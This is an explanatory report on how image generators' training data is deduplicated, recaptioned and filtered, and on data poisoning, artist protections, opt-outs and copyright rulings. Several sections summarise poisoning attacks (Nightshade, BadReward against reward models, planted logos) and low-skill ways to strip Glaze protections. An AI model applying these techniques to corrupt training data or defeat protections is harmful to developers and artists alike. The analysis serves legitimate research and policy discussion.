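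*From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) describes removing near-duplicates with a similarity threshold. After searching for exact and near-duplicates, the team compared embeddings within clusters and kept the best image from any group with a similarity above 0.99. ByteDance's *Seedream 2.0* (2025) also combines deduplication with clustering, and uses the clusters to balance the subjects in the dataset.

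Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists a filter for duplicate and near-duplicate image-text pairs, but does not describe how it works or report how much it removed. If the filter compares captions as well as images, copies of a photograph with different captions could remain in the dataset.

Many of these models can also edit pictures, which requires training on near-duplicates. A model learns to follow an instruction such as "remove the hat" from two pictures that differ only in the hat. Tencent's developers collected over 100 million pairs and larger sets of related images, partly by searching clusters of similar web pictures. These pairs resemble the product templates that Stable Diffusion copied. The risk of copying may be smaller in editing, because the model receives the first picture as input and needs to store less of what the two have in common. However, Tencent's report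 describes no test for copying in its account of this data.

### What the largest companies disclose

The companies behind the most widely used generators publish much less. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions deduplication and adds that the developers gave similar images less weight, to reduce the risk of overfitting. If each of *k* similar images has a weight of 1/*k*, the group counts as one image in the training average:

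$$k\cdot\frac{1}{k}=1$$

This would keep the variety within the group while removing its extra influence. Google doesn't publish the weights it used or the share of images affected. The evaluations it lists cover image quality and harmful content, but not copying or poisoning.

Google's newer image models belong to its Gemini family. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* refers readers to another model's card for all information about training data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which EU law requires, covers Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. It lists deduplication as one of several processing steps but gives no method or figures.

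Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is the equivalent document for FLUX 3. It says the training set has more than a billion images and mentions deduplication, again without details. The company's *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), which California law requires, adds nothing about deduplication. NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, which covers one model in the earlier FLUX.2 family, lists the quantity of data and the methods of collecting and labelling it as "Undisclosed".

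OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filters for personal information and harmful content. It doesn't mention duplicates, captions, memorisation or poisoning. In 2022, OpenAI described how it searched for duplicates in DALL·E 2's data and published the result of its copying test.

In the table below, the last column covers only tests that developers report alongside their account of the training data.

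| Model | How developers find duplicates | Share removed | Captions | AI-generated images | Test for copying or poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | SSCD, 16,000 clusters | Only in a chart | Half original, half machine-written | No filter listed | Copying, on small models |
| Imagen 4 (2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Written by Gemini | Removed | None |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Original, machine-written and combined | Removed | None |
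| HunyuanImage 3.0 (2025) | File hash, then embedding clusters | Over 55% by all filters | Machine-written, four lengths | Removed | None |
| Z-Image (2025) | Perceptual hash, then linked neighbours | Undisclosed | Machine-written tags, short and long texts | Removed | None |
| HiDream-O1-Image (2026) | SSCD, 16,000 clusters | About 20% as duplicates | Machine-written, three levels of detail | No filter listed | None |
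| FLUX 3 (2026) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Some from its own models included | None |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None |

A company may test its model for copies of training images without publishing the results. Outsiders then can't tell whether it found no copies or did not test.

The three companies also train on material from their users, which gives outsiders another way to add images to a dataset. Black Forest Labs, for example, may use data from people who access its models through its API, unless they opt out. None of the three documents explains how the company checks this data for poisoning.

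### Captions written by other models

Developers recaption images mainly because alt text leaves out much of what an image shows. Esser and colleagues trained one model on original captions and another on an even mix of original captions and descriptions by CogVLM, a captioning model. The model trained on the mix drew what the prompt asked for 50% of the time, compared with 43% for the other model. For prompts about where objects should be, its success rate was 18%, compared with 6.5%. Its success rate for colours was slightly lower.

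Stable Diffusion 3's developers kept half of the original captions because a generator trained only on machine-written captions can lose concepts that the captioning model doesn't know. Qwen-Image's developers also kept some, since web captions often name plants and cartoon characters that a captioning model would miss.

Keeping original captions also keeps some of the poisoned ones. Suppose an attacker captions photographs of cats as dogs. If half of the photographs keep their false captions and CogVLM correctly describes the rest, the attacker needs about twice as many images to produce the same number of false pairs. Replacing every caption would defend better against mislabelling, though it did little against Nightshade.

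A machine-written caption can still depend on the original text. HiDream.ai gives its captioning model any user tags and source descriptions that come with an image. This helps with names, but an attacker's false description could influence the new caption. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) describes a safer method in which two models write captions from the image alone and a checking step removes captions with invented objects or wrongly copied text. But one of the captioning models also does the checking, so it may miss its own mistakes.

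An attacker can also target the captioning model. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which poisoning a captioning model indirectly changed an image generator's training data. The image files would pass every check, because the error comes from the developer's own software. Such an attack could affect several generators, since developers often use the same captioning models. The developers of Qwen-Image, HiDream-O1-Image and LLaDA-Image all used models from Alibaba's Qwen family, as did Chandrasegaran and colleagues for their dataset of freely licensed images.

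Using several captioning models makes this more likely to be noticed. For MONET, Aubin and colleagues recaptioned the images with four models and also kept the original alt text. A curator could look for images whose descriptions disagree, though many disagreements would be ordinary mistakes. When people corrected machine-written captions for 1,520 images in a study by Chandrasegaran and colleagues, they often found errors in the number and positions of objects.

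The same variety should help against memorisation, since Somepalli and colleagues found less copying when each image had several captions. Tencent's developers divide each description into parts and combine them differently during training, in English or Chinese, at lengths from about 30 to 1,000 words. One of their aims is to reduce overfitting. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes a similar method that selects from captions of different lengths during training. Neither report measures whether this reduces copying. A single caption of 1,000 words could increase copying, because it would fit only one image.

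Captions can also separate a repeated detail from the rest of a picture. Z-Image's developers prompt their captioning model to mention any visible text or watermark. If every caption for pictures with a certain logo names it, the generator can link the logo to its name instead of to the objects around it. This might weaken the attack by Jang and colleagues, which relied on captions that didn't mention the logo. Nobody has tested this defence, and the captioning model might miss a logo that an attacker has blended into the scene.

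### Filters that shrink the dataset

Developers discard more images for being small, blurred, over-compressed, unattractive or watermarked than for being duplicates. Mage-Flow's developers started with about 10 billion captioned images and kept 1.3 billion.

With a fixed amount of training, a smaller dataset means more passes over each image. If a developer trains for *S* steps with *B* images per step and keeps a fraction *q* of *N* images, the average number of passes is:

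$$\text{passes}=\frac{S\,B}{q\,N}$$

In one set of experiments, Esser and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps with 4,096 images per step, or about 2 billion images in all. A run of that length would use about a fifth of a 10-billion-image dataset, and would make only about 1.6 passes through a dataset of 1.3 billion images.

The final stages of training are a bigger concern because developers often use a much smaller set of their best images. Qwen-Image's developers, for example, kept only the highest-quality images in each category. Bonnaire's experiments suggest that a model starts copying its training images sooner when the set is smaller. Any duplicate left in the smaller set also makes up a far larger share of it than it did of the full dataset.

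How developers prepare images affects how similar the training passes are to one another. Esser and colleagues saved time by computing the compressed version of each image once and storing it, but the model then trained on the same crop in every pass. LLaDA-Image's developers used random crops in early training, so the model trained on different parts of a picture.

Quality filters can also increase the share of poisoned images, because an attacker can choose large, sharp and attractive pictures, which pass these filters more often than ordinary web images do. Nightshade estimates from small tests that poisoning "dog" in LAION-Aesthetic would take at least 12,000 images. If a filter kept only 13% of the clean dog pictures, as Mage-Flow's pipeline did overall, about 1,600 surviving poisoned images would be enough.

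Mage-Flow's developers also added images of rare objects and styles, including synthetic images. If the new images are clean, they dilute any poison among the few existing images of a concept. Z-Image's developers sample some subjects more often to increase their influence. This doesn't change the share of poison within a subject, and it repeats each of the subject's images more often, much as extra copies in the dataset would.

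Strict filtering may not improve the model. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares two generators, one trained on a deduplicated and recaptioned version of LAION's data and the other on the same data after further filtering. The extra filter made the images worse overall, and the score for drawing legible text fell from 0.52 to 0.12. The developers decided not to use the filter.

ByteDance's filters for Seedream 2.0 excluded images with small defects such as watermarks and subtitles, which affected about 35% of its collection. For Seedream 3.0, ByteDance trained a detector to mark the damaged areas and ignored the training error there, which enlarged the usable dataset by 21.7% (*Seedream 3.0 Technical Report*, 2025). The same technique might reduce template copying if a developer ignored the error on a repeated background after the model had seen it a few times.

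Filters for AI-generated images mainly protect quality, because such images often contain visible mistakes, but they also help against memorisation and poisoning. If an older generator has copied a photograph, each AI-generated copy on the web makes the photograph appear more often in the next dataset. A logo planted in one model can also spread to another through generated images. Tencent's developers removed every image from sources with a high proportion of AI-generated pictures, which would also exclude poisoned images that someone had generated and uploaded in large numbers to one site.

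Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 partly on pictures from its FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 models. Yarkoni and Livni had found template copies in the output of Flux Schnell, one of the FLUX.1 models, so some copied content could have passed to FLUX 3. The company doesn't report whether it checked for such copying.

### Poisoned preferences

After training on captioned images, many developers adjust a generator to produce pictures that people prefer. Raters see two images for the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model, which scores how much people would like an image, then learns from these choices by minimising:

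$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(p,x_w)-r(p,x_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *p* is the prompt, $x_w$ the chosen image, $x_l$ the rejected one and *r* the reward model's score. If the chosen image scores 2 points higher, σ is 0.88, so the model predicts that raters will choose it 88% of the time. The developer then trains the generator to produce images with high scores. Another method, DPO, trains the generator directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

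Duan and colleagues showed that an attacker could poison this stage too. Like Nightshade, their attack, BadReward, uses images that look ordinary and fit their prompts, but whose embeddings resemble those of a different subject. Honest raters prefer these images to poor alternatives, so the reward model learns to favour the hidden subject. In tests on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the attack succeeded in up to 96.88% of cases.

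That figure is the best result across several goals and methods. This version of the attack also requires the attacker to submit image pairs for rating and to know which openly available network the reward model uses. Duan and colleagues assume that an attacker can submit pairs, but they did not confirm this at any company. Checks on the raters still wouldn't stop the attack, because the raters do nothing wrong.

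Preference training has quickly become common. In a survey of 14 generators, Duan and colleagues found it in every model released since August 2025 with a public technical report, including Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage 3.0 and Z-Image. They found no reported use before May 2025, but their survey doesn't include Stable Diffusion 3, which Esser and colleagues adjusted with DPO in 2024.

Training on clean preference data can also reverse earlier poisoning. Duan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that it drew Donald Trump when asked for a joker, then trained it on clean preferences, and the effect gradually faded. However, the clean training used many prompts about jokers, and a developer who didn't know the attacker's subject might not include enough prompts about it.

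### Licensed and public-domain images

Some developers avoid part of the copyright problem by training on images they have permission to use. HiDream.ai combined licensed collections with web images, and Black Forest Labs has agreements with rights holders and other suppliers. Anyone can use public collections such as Public Domain 12M and GPIC, a set of 100 million freely licensed images that Chandrasegaran and colleagues published.

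Using pictures with permission doesn't prevent memorisation, because these collections contain repeated pictures too. Chandrasegaran and colleagues removed duplicates from every group with a similarity of at least 0.9625. Between 0.9 and 0.9625, they removed duplicates only from groups of five or more. In this lower range, the rule targets the most repeated pictures and leaves small groups alone, where false matches are probably more likely.

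Copying may even be more likely in these collections because they are smaller. A picture in Public Domain 12M has about 190 times the weight in the training average that it would have in LAION-2B. A copy of a public-domain painting is usually harmless, but photographers grant the free licences for their photographs, and the people pictured may never have agreed to this use.

Open collections offer little protection against poisoning. Anyone can upload a picture to Flickr or Wikimedia Commons under a free licence, and a filter that selects images by licence will accept it. An attacker would take a greater risk with a commercial supplier that knows its contributors, because the supplier could trace poisoned images to an account and remove everything that account uploaded, provided its images come from those contributors. Black Forest Labs used no crawlers of its own for FLUX 3, but some of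 its data came from other companies under confidential agreements, so outsiders can't check where those images originated.

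## What artists and hosts can do

Artists and the sites that host their work can block crawlers from a picture, alter it before posting it, or look for evidence afterwards that a model trained on it. They have no control over a developer's filters or duplicate search. Blocking and altering affect only the copies they control, and a popular picture has many others.

### Crawler rules and blocking

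A website can publish a small text file, robots.txt, that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. In an example from UC San Diego's *How can visual artists protect their work from AI crawlers*, the file allows Googlebot, Google's search crawler, and disallows GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. The internet's standards body formalised the robots.txt rules in 2022, but they aren't legally binding, and each crawler's operator decides whether to comply.

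The art site DeviantArt introduced two tags, "noai" and "noimageai", which a site can send with an image or put in a page's code. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* describes them as informal and not standardised. Still, img2dataset, the program most people used to download LAION's images, skips images that arrive with either tag unless the user turns this off. A host can therefore keep a picture out of later downloads even if a crawler recorded its address years ago. The tags don't affect files already saved, including those in hosted datasets such as MONET.

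*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested how AI crawlers respond to robots.txt and surveyed 203 professional artists. Most crawlers run by large companies obeyed the file, with ByteDance's Bytespider the clearest exception. Tests like this probably overstate compliance because they cover crawlers that identify themselves and miss scrapers disguised as ordinary browsers or as crawlers that the site admits.

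Many artists can't use robots.txt. Most of the artists in the survey didn't know about it, and most artists' websites ran on hosting services that didn't let them edit the file, so the host decides what goes in it.

A host can also refuse a crawler's requests, either on its own servers or through a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic. This doesn't depend on the crawler's cooperation. Liu and colleagues found that it protected sites better than robots.txt, although few sites used it. A well-disguised scraper can still get through, and a host that blocks too broadly may shut out the search engines that bring an artist customers.

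None of these measures protects copies on other sites. If an illustrator blocks every AI crawler from their own site, crawlers may still download the same picture from a fan's blog or a poster shop.

### The European Union's reservation of rights

European law gives some opt-outs legal force. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information) if they have lawful access to them. This permission does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the work, for example in machine-readable form if it is online. A developer then needs a licence to mine the work.

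Rights holders can't opt out of a separate exception for scientific research, as Heise's *AI Training* explains in its coverage of a German case.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the requirement applies whether or not a company has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code also promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt. The AI Office, which supervises these duties, gained enforcement powers only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether the duties change what developers do.

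In the German case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION itself because it had downloaded photographs from a picture site to check them against their captions while building LAION-5B. The site's terms prohibited automated programs from scraping it. The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and the case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*

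The court held that the research exception protected LAION because it is a non-commercial research association, even though companies could also use the dataset. It held that the general exception protected LAION too, because the site had stated its reservation only in ordinary prose. Under the court's reading, software must be able to interpret a reservation and automatically leave the content alone, and the claimant hadn't shown that software could do this with terms written in prose in 2021.

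Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) points out that this settles little for newer cases. Language models can now read a site's terms, so a court might accept the same sentence as machine-readable for a download made in 2025. Courts in other countries have also taken different positions, though not in cases about AI training. One in Amsterdam required a reservation that automated systems can detect and process, while a Danish court accepted a ban written in a site's public data policy.

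If the ruling allows a research group to compile a list despite reservations, that list can contain the addresses of reserved pictures. A commercial developer who downloads those pictures makes new copies and presumably needs to rely on Article 4, so the developer has to check for reservations again when downloading.

Artists who want to be safe have to use several opt-out signals at once. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* reports that the Commission's consultation on opt-out methods covered seven of these and found strong disagreement. Some apply to a website, others to a page or an image file, and IPTC found that sites which use one often don't use the others. An international working group was trying to agree on common terms, but by December 2025 its draft defined only two, and the group wasn't close to agreeing on either.

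The EU's Court of Justice is considering how far Article 4 extends in a case about Google's Gemini chatbot. In November 2026 its adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, concluded that the exception generally covers the training of language models. His opinion isn't binding, and he also advised the judges not to answer the questions about training because they were hypothetical in that case, according to the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). If the judges take the same view and extend it to images, a valid reservation will be the main way for European artists to refuse the use of their work for training.

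### One opt-out for every copy

A crawler rule covers an image only at a particular web address. A tag inside the image file travels with the file, but many sites strip such tags from uploaded pictures. A duplicate search compares the pictures themselves, so it could link an opt-out at one address to copies at other addresses.

Suppose a picture has 40 copies in a web crawl and only the one on the artist's own site carries an opt-out. If the developer deduplicates first and keeps one copy at random, there is a 39 in 40 chance that it has no opt-out and the model trains on it. If the developer removes the opted-out copy first and then deduplicates, the model trains on one of the other 39. To respect the artist's choice, the developer has to find all the copies first, then remove them all if any carries a valid opt-out.

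An artist who gets only some copies of a picture removed may gain very little. In the experiment by López Amado and colleagues, models memorised a picture with eight copies almost as strongly as one with 800. A photographer could therefore get hundreds of copies removed and the model could still reproduce the picture.

The Commission has been finishing a study of a central registry, in which rights holders would record reservations using digital fingerprints of their works. A developer could compute an embedding $\phi(x)$ for each training image and remove the image if:

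$$\max_{r\in R}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(x),\phi(r)\big)>\tau$$

Here *R* is the set of registered pictures, sim is the similarity of two embeddings, and τ is the cut-off. Many developers already run a similar search, so cost is a weak reason for a company that trains large models not to run this one.

The usual detection errors would matter less here than in an automatic hash check. A developer who wrongly drops some similar photographs of the Eiffel Tower loses little. Missed copies are a bigger problem for artists. A copy detector can overlook an illustration that fills a small part of a product photograph, such as a print on a mug, so the photograph would stay in the dataset.

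Handling ownership would be harder than searching for matches. Someone could register a public-domain painting or a competitor's photographs, so the registry would need a way to check claims and settle disputes. A photographer might also have licensed a picture for training through one agency and reserved it everywhere else. The fingerprint would match both the licensed and the reserved copies, so the developer would need a record of the licence to know which to keep.

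### How Glaze alters a picture

Crawler rules don't stop an imitator who saves a few dozen pictures by hand and fine-tunes a model on them. Glaze, the Chicago team's tool, is meant to make such fine-tuning fail.

The program first makes a version of the artwork in a very different style. A charcoal portrait might become something like an abstract oil painting. Glaze then makes small changes to the original until the generator's compression network processes it almost as if it were the restyled version. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion*, write the general method as:

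$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\|E(x+\delta)-E(x_g)\big\|^2\qquad\text{with}\qquad\|\delta\|\le\kappa$$

The compression network is *E*, the original picture is *x*, and δ is the change to its pixels. For Glaze, $x_g$ is the restyled version. The limit κ keeps the change hard to see, though Glaze's own measure of visibility is closer to human perception than the one in this formula. People still see a charcoal portrait, but the model learns the wrong style for that artist. Glaze only tries to spoil imitations of one artist. Nightshade uses similar pixel changes to alter a picture's apparent subject, which is meant to damage the model for everyone who uses it.

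In the 2023 paper on Glaze, artists judged that the tool had disrupted style imitation over 92% of the time in ordinary conditions, and over 85% of the time when the imitator tried countermeasures.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found much weaker protection in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested Glaze and two similar tools against methods that need little skill, such as adding noise to a picture and then upscaling it with an ordinary program. With the most effective method, people judged imitations made from protected pictures to be nearly as good as those made from unprotected ones. Changing the fine-tuning set-up, without trying to remove the protection, also weakened Glaze considerably. This suggests that Glaze's original results depended partly on the particular training method used in the tests.

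The developers have kept updating the tool. Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* lists changes in version 2.1 to resist a new attack, while the announcement of version 2.2 mentions only support for newer graphics cards. Updates help only with pictures that artists haven't posted yet, because they can't change copies that imitators have already saved.

Styborski and colleagues looked for a weakness that many tools share. They studied textual inversion, in which a model learns a new "word". The model learns most from pictures with low to moderate noise. When a picture is nearly clean, the input contains almost no trace of the noise, so the model's best guess is close to zero whatever the picture shows, and it learns little. It also learns little when the picture is nearly all noise, because the noise is then plainly visible in the input.

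Many protection tools work by raising the model's training error, mainly at low and medium noise levels. In a test on 1,000 LAION images, one such tool increased Stable Diffusion 1.5's error at those levels but made no difference at high ones. An imitator can therefore avoid much of the protection by training only at high noise levels.

The full method also saves each picture as a JPEG, which weakens the finest alterations, and ignores the training error outside the object of interest. JPEG compression alone wasn't enough, but with all the steps together, pictures with six kinds of protection gave results as good as those from clean pictures.

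The model learned new objects in those tests, so they are less direct evidence about painting styles. An imitator has to reproduce brushwork and line quality as well as shapes and colours, and training only at high noise levels may lose some of that detail. Hönig and colleagues used artists' work in their tests, so their results are stronger evidence against Glaze.

### Poisoning as a deterrent

The Chicago team presents Nightshade as a way to deter developers from training on pictures whose artists have opted out. Crawlers face no penalty for ignoring robots.txt, and most illustrators can't afford a lawsuit. If pictures with an opt-out might also be poisoned, developers have a practical reason to respect it. By this argument, poisoning is fair because developers can avoid it by not training on those pictures.

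Poisoning can also harm developers who respect every opt-out signal, because they can still download a poisoned picture that someone has reposted without the opt-out. Researchers whom European law allows to use the picture would get the poison too. The damage could fall on the developers with the least money, since a large company can train a detector such as LightShed, but a student or a small open-source project may not have the means.

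The objection to Glaze is that it may give artists false security. They might post work online that they would otherwise have kept private, and Hönig and colleagues concluded that such tools can't reliably protect artists. About 60% of artists in the survey by Liu and colleagues had cut back on the work they shared online, and two thirds had used Glaze, according to UC San Diego.

Glaze's developers have told artists that it isn't a permanent solution. It can still be useful without stopping a determined imitator, because someone who wants a quick imitation may not bother to remove Glaze's changes from the pictures and may imitate another artist instead. That helps the artist who uses Glaze but not the other artist.

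On the evidence so far, Glaze is worth using on pictures an artist would post anyway, but it isn't a good reason to post more. The case for Nightshade is weaker. It deters developers only if they expect damage they can't easily prevent, and LightShed's results make it hard to believe that large companies expect this. The argument would need evidence that a developer changed its scraping or bought licences because of poisoned images.

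### Testing whether a model trained on a picture

An artist who suspects that a model was trained on their work can start by searching public datasets for it. Companies covered by the AI Act must also publish a summary that lists the top 10% of the domains they scraped, with a shorter list for small companies. The summary might show that a company scraped a large portfolio site, but it doesn't show which pictures the company used, and it probably won't list an artist's personal website.

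The alternative is a membership test based on how well the model removes noise from a picture. Such tests worked well on small CIFAR-10 models, but those models had trained on each photograph many times. The gap Kaiser and Kollmann measured in stronger models is a difference between averages, which can be too small to identify a single picture.

Suppose a test of a large model flags 3% of the training images and 1% of the others. If there was an even chance beforehand that the model had trained on a picture, a positive result raises the probability to only 75%:

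$$\frac{0.5\times0.03}{0.5\times0.03+0.5\times0.01}=0.75$$

The same weak test becomes useful for a photographer with 1,000 pictures. It should flag about 10 if the developer used none of them and about 30 if the developer used them all. If the results for each picture are independent, chance would typically shift the count by about three either way, so 30 flags would be strong evidence that the developer used the photographer's work.

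Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2025) developed a test on this principle in *CDI*. They found that existing tests couldn't reliably tell whether a large diffusion model had trained on a particular image, but that combining several signals across a set of as few as 70 pictures could show with more than 99% confidence that a model had trained on the set.

The test needs similar pictures that the developer can't have used, such as unpublished work by the same photographer. If the unpublished pictures are rejects or come from a later period, the model may handle them differently for reasons unrelated to training. The test also needs the model's noise estimates, which are easy to get from a downloadable model but not from one that a company runs on its own servers.

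A positive test result doesn't identify which copy of a picture the developer downloaded. If the picture was on both the photographer's site, which had an opt-out, and a customer's site, which didn't, the test would give much the same result whichever copy the developer used. The photographer would need the developer's records to show that the developer had ignored the opt-out.

### What changes when an artist's work is missing

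A membership test can show that a picture was in the training data, but not that it affected a particular output. A researcher could find out by retraining the model without the picture and generating the image again. Doing this for millions of pictures is too expensive, so earlier studies mostly estimated the effect.

In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford at MIT published a way to remove pictures from a generator without retraining it, in *Nature Communications*. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) explains that they built generators from many smaller components, each trained on a different part of the data. They removed a picture by switching off every component trained on it, and could do the same for all the pictures by one artist or of one person.

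For each generated image, they measured the largest change that removing any single piece of the data could cause, which they call the counterfactual radius:

$$R(x)=\max_{S}\;d\big(x,\,x_{-S}\big)$$

*x* is the generated image, $x_{-S}$ is the version the model would have made without the piece *S*, and *d* is the difference between them. A piece can be one picture or an artist's whole output. A small radius means no single piece had much effect.

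The researchers trained 24 of these generators on datasets from 256 to over 160,000 images. The radius shrank steadily as the dataset grew, whether they compared pixels or content. With large datasets, they could often remove an artist's entire work and get almost the same picture. For one generator trained on public-domain art by 744 artists, they showed what an image would have been without each artist.

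Dai and Gifford found the same decline when they trained 1,282 separate models at a small scale, so the unusual generators don't seem to explain the result. The decline also held when they always removed the same fraction of the data, so it isn't simply because one picture makes up less of a bigger dataset.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a near copy of the Ann Graham Lotz photograph. A model that had never trained on any version of the photograph would have almost no chance of doing so. So Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* can't be right in general when it suggests that even an output that looks exactly like an artist's work would stay the same if the work were missing from the training data. Near copies are rare enough, though, to have little effect on results for typical images.

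If a picture has 100 copies in the dataset and a researcher removes one, the other 99 remain and the output hardly changes, so the model's most obvious imitations would seem to have no source. The researcher has to treat all the copies as one picture. Dai and Gifford's method would work poorly on scraped data, because copies spread over many parts of the dataset would mean switching off most of the components. Deduplicating the data first, or putting all copies of a picture in the same part, would avoid this.

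The fixed-fraction test is inconclusive for duplicates. After losing 1% of a varied collection of portraits, a model can still learn what faces look like from the rest. But if that 1% consists of copies of one photograph, nothing else in the data can replace its exact details.

The study suggests that, for most artists, opting out alone won't change what a model draws. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), Dai discusses David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*. A model trained without Hockney's own pictures might still produce something similar, because parodies and other traces of the painting could remain in the data. An opt-out can still prevent an exact copy if it removes every near-duplicate, and it lets artists refuse to take part whatever the effect on the model.

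Artists can have a larger effect together than their individual effects suggest. *Guda* (2026), a method for estimating the influence of whole groups of training images, is based on the observation that adding up the effects of single images gives the wrong answer for a group. Two painters with similar styles can each seem unnecessary because the model can learn the style from the other. If both opt out, it may not learn the style at all. Payments based on the effect of removing one artist would therefore give both painters almost nothing.

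Dai and Gifford think their result could help companies argue that their outputs don't derive from any one person's work. Dai also noted an irony for anyone who regards training itself as infringement: "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, expects courts to need other ways to decide whether a similarity results from copying. For a near copy, a court can compare the two pictures and ask whether the original was in the training data, without measuring its influence on every other output.

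### Court rulings on memorised works

The best-known case about an image generator is Getty Images' claim against Stability AI in London. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports that Getty dropped its claim about training for lack of a connection to the UK, and dropped its claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts involved. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stable Diffusion itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the UK.

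Joanna Smith, a judge in the High Court of England and Wales, rejected that claim in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). She accepted that an infringing copy needn't be a physical object, but held that the model's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". She described the weights as purely the product of patterns and features learnt in training, in a passage quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025).

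This accurately describes how the model treats nearly all its training images. The files for an early version of Stable Diffusion take up about 4 GB, or less than two bytes for each of the 2.3 billion images in LAION-2B. That is far too little to store them all but enough for a few hundred, which is about how many researchers have extracted. Kowalczuk and colleagues also recovered memorised images after pruning had stopped their captions from reproducing them, which is difficult to explain unless the weights hold some form of those images. Whether that makes the model a "copy" is a legal question that can't be settled by extraction studies.

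Smith did find some trade mark infringement, in generated pictures that reproduced Getty's watermarks. Like the logos that Jang and colleagues planted, a watermark appears on many different photographs, so removing duplicates wouldn't have prevented the infringement.

Getty got permission to appeal on the copyright point, but Stability AI was refused permission to appeal on the trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reports that Getty asked the Court of Appeal to overturn the ruling in November 2026. The appeal can't decide whether training on Getty's pictures was lawful, because Getty had withdrawn that claim.

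A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached a different conclusion. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics that its language models could reproduce. The court held that lyrics memorised in a model's weights are copies, and that the exception for text and data mining doesn't cover them. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* contrasts this with the Hamburg ruling in LAION's favour, which dealt only with steps taken before training. If courts applied the Munich reasoning to pictures, a developer could lawfully download a photograph for training and still infringe copyright because the model memorised it.

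*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) is stricter about a chatbot's answers than about training. A chatbot that retrieves a news article can infringe the publisher's rights if its answer recognisably reuses the wording and saves the user from reading the original. The provider is responsible if such reuse is inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against it. The opinion concerns news articles that a chatbot looks up, not memorised pictures. If courts applied the same standard to image generators, a developer's record of removing duplicates and testing for copies could become important evidence.

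In 2024, a US federal judge allowed a group of artists to pursue a claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of their work. That decision only let the case continue. Evox Productions, a company that photographs cars, has since sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt over at least 100,000 pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.
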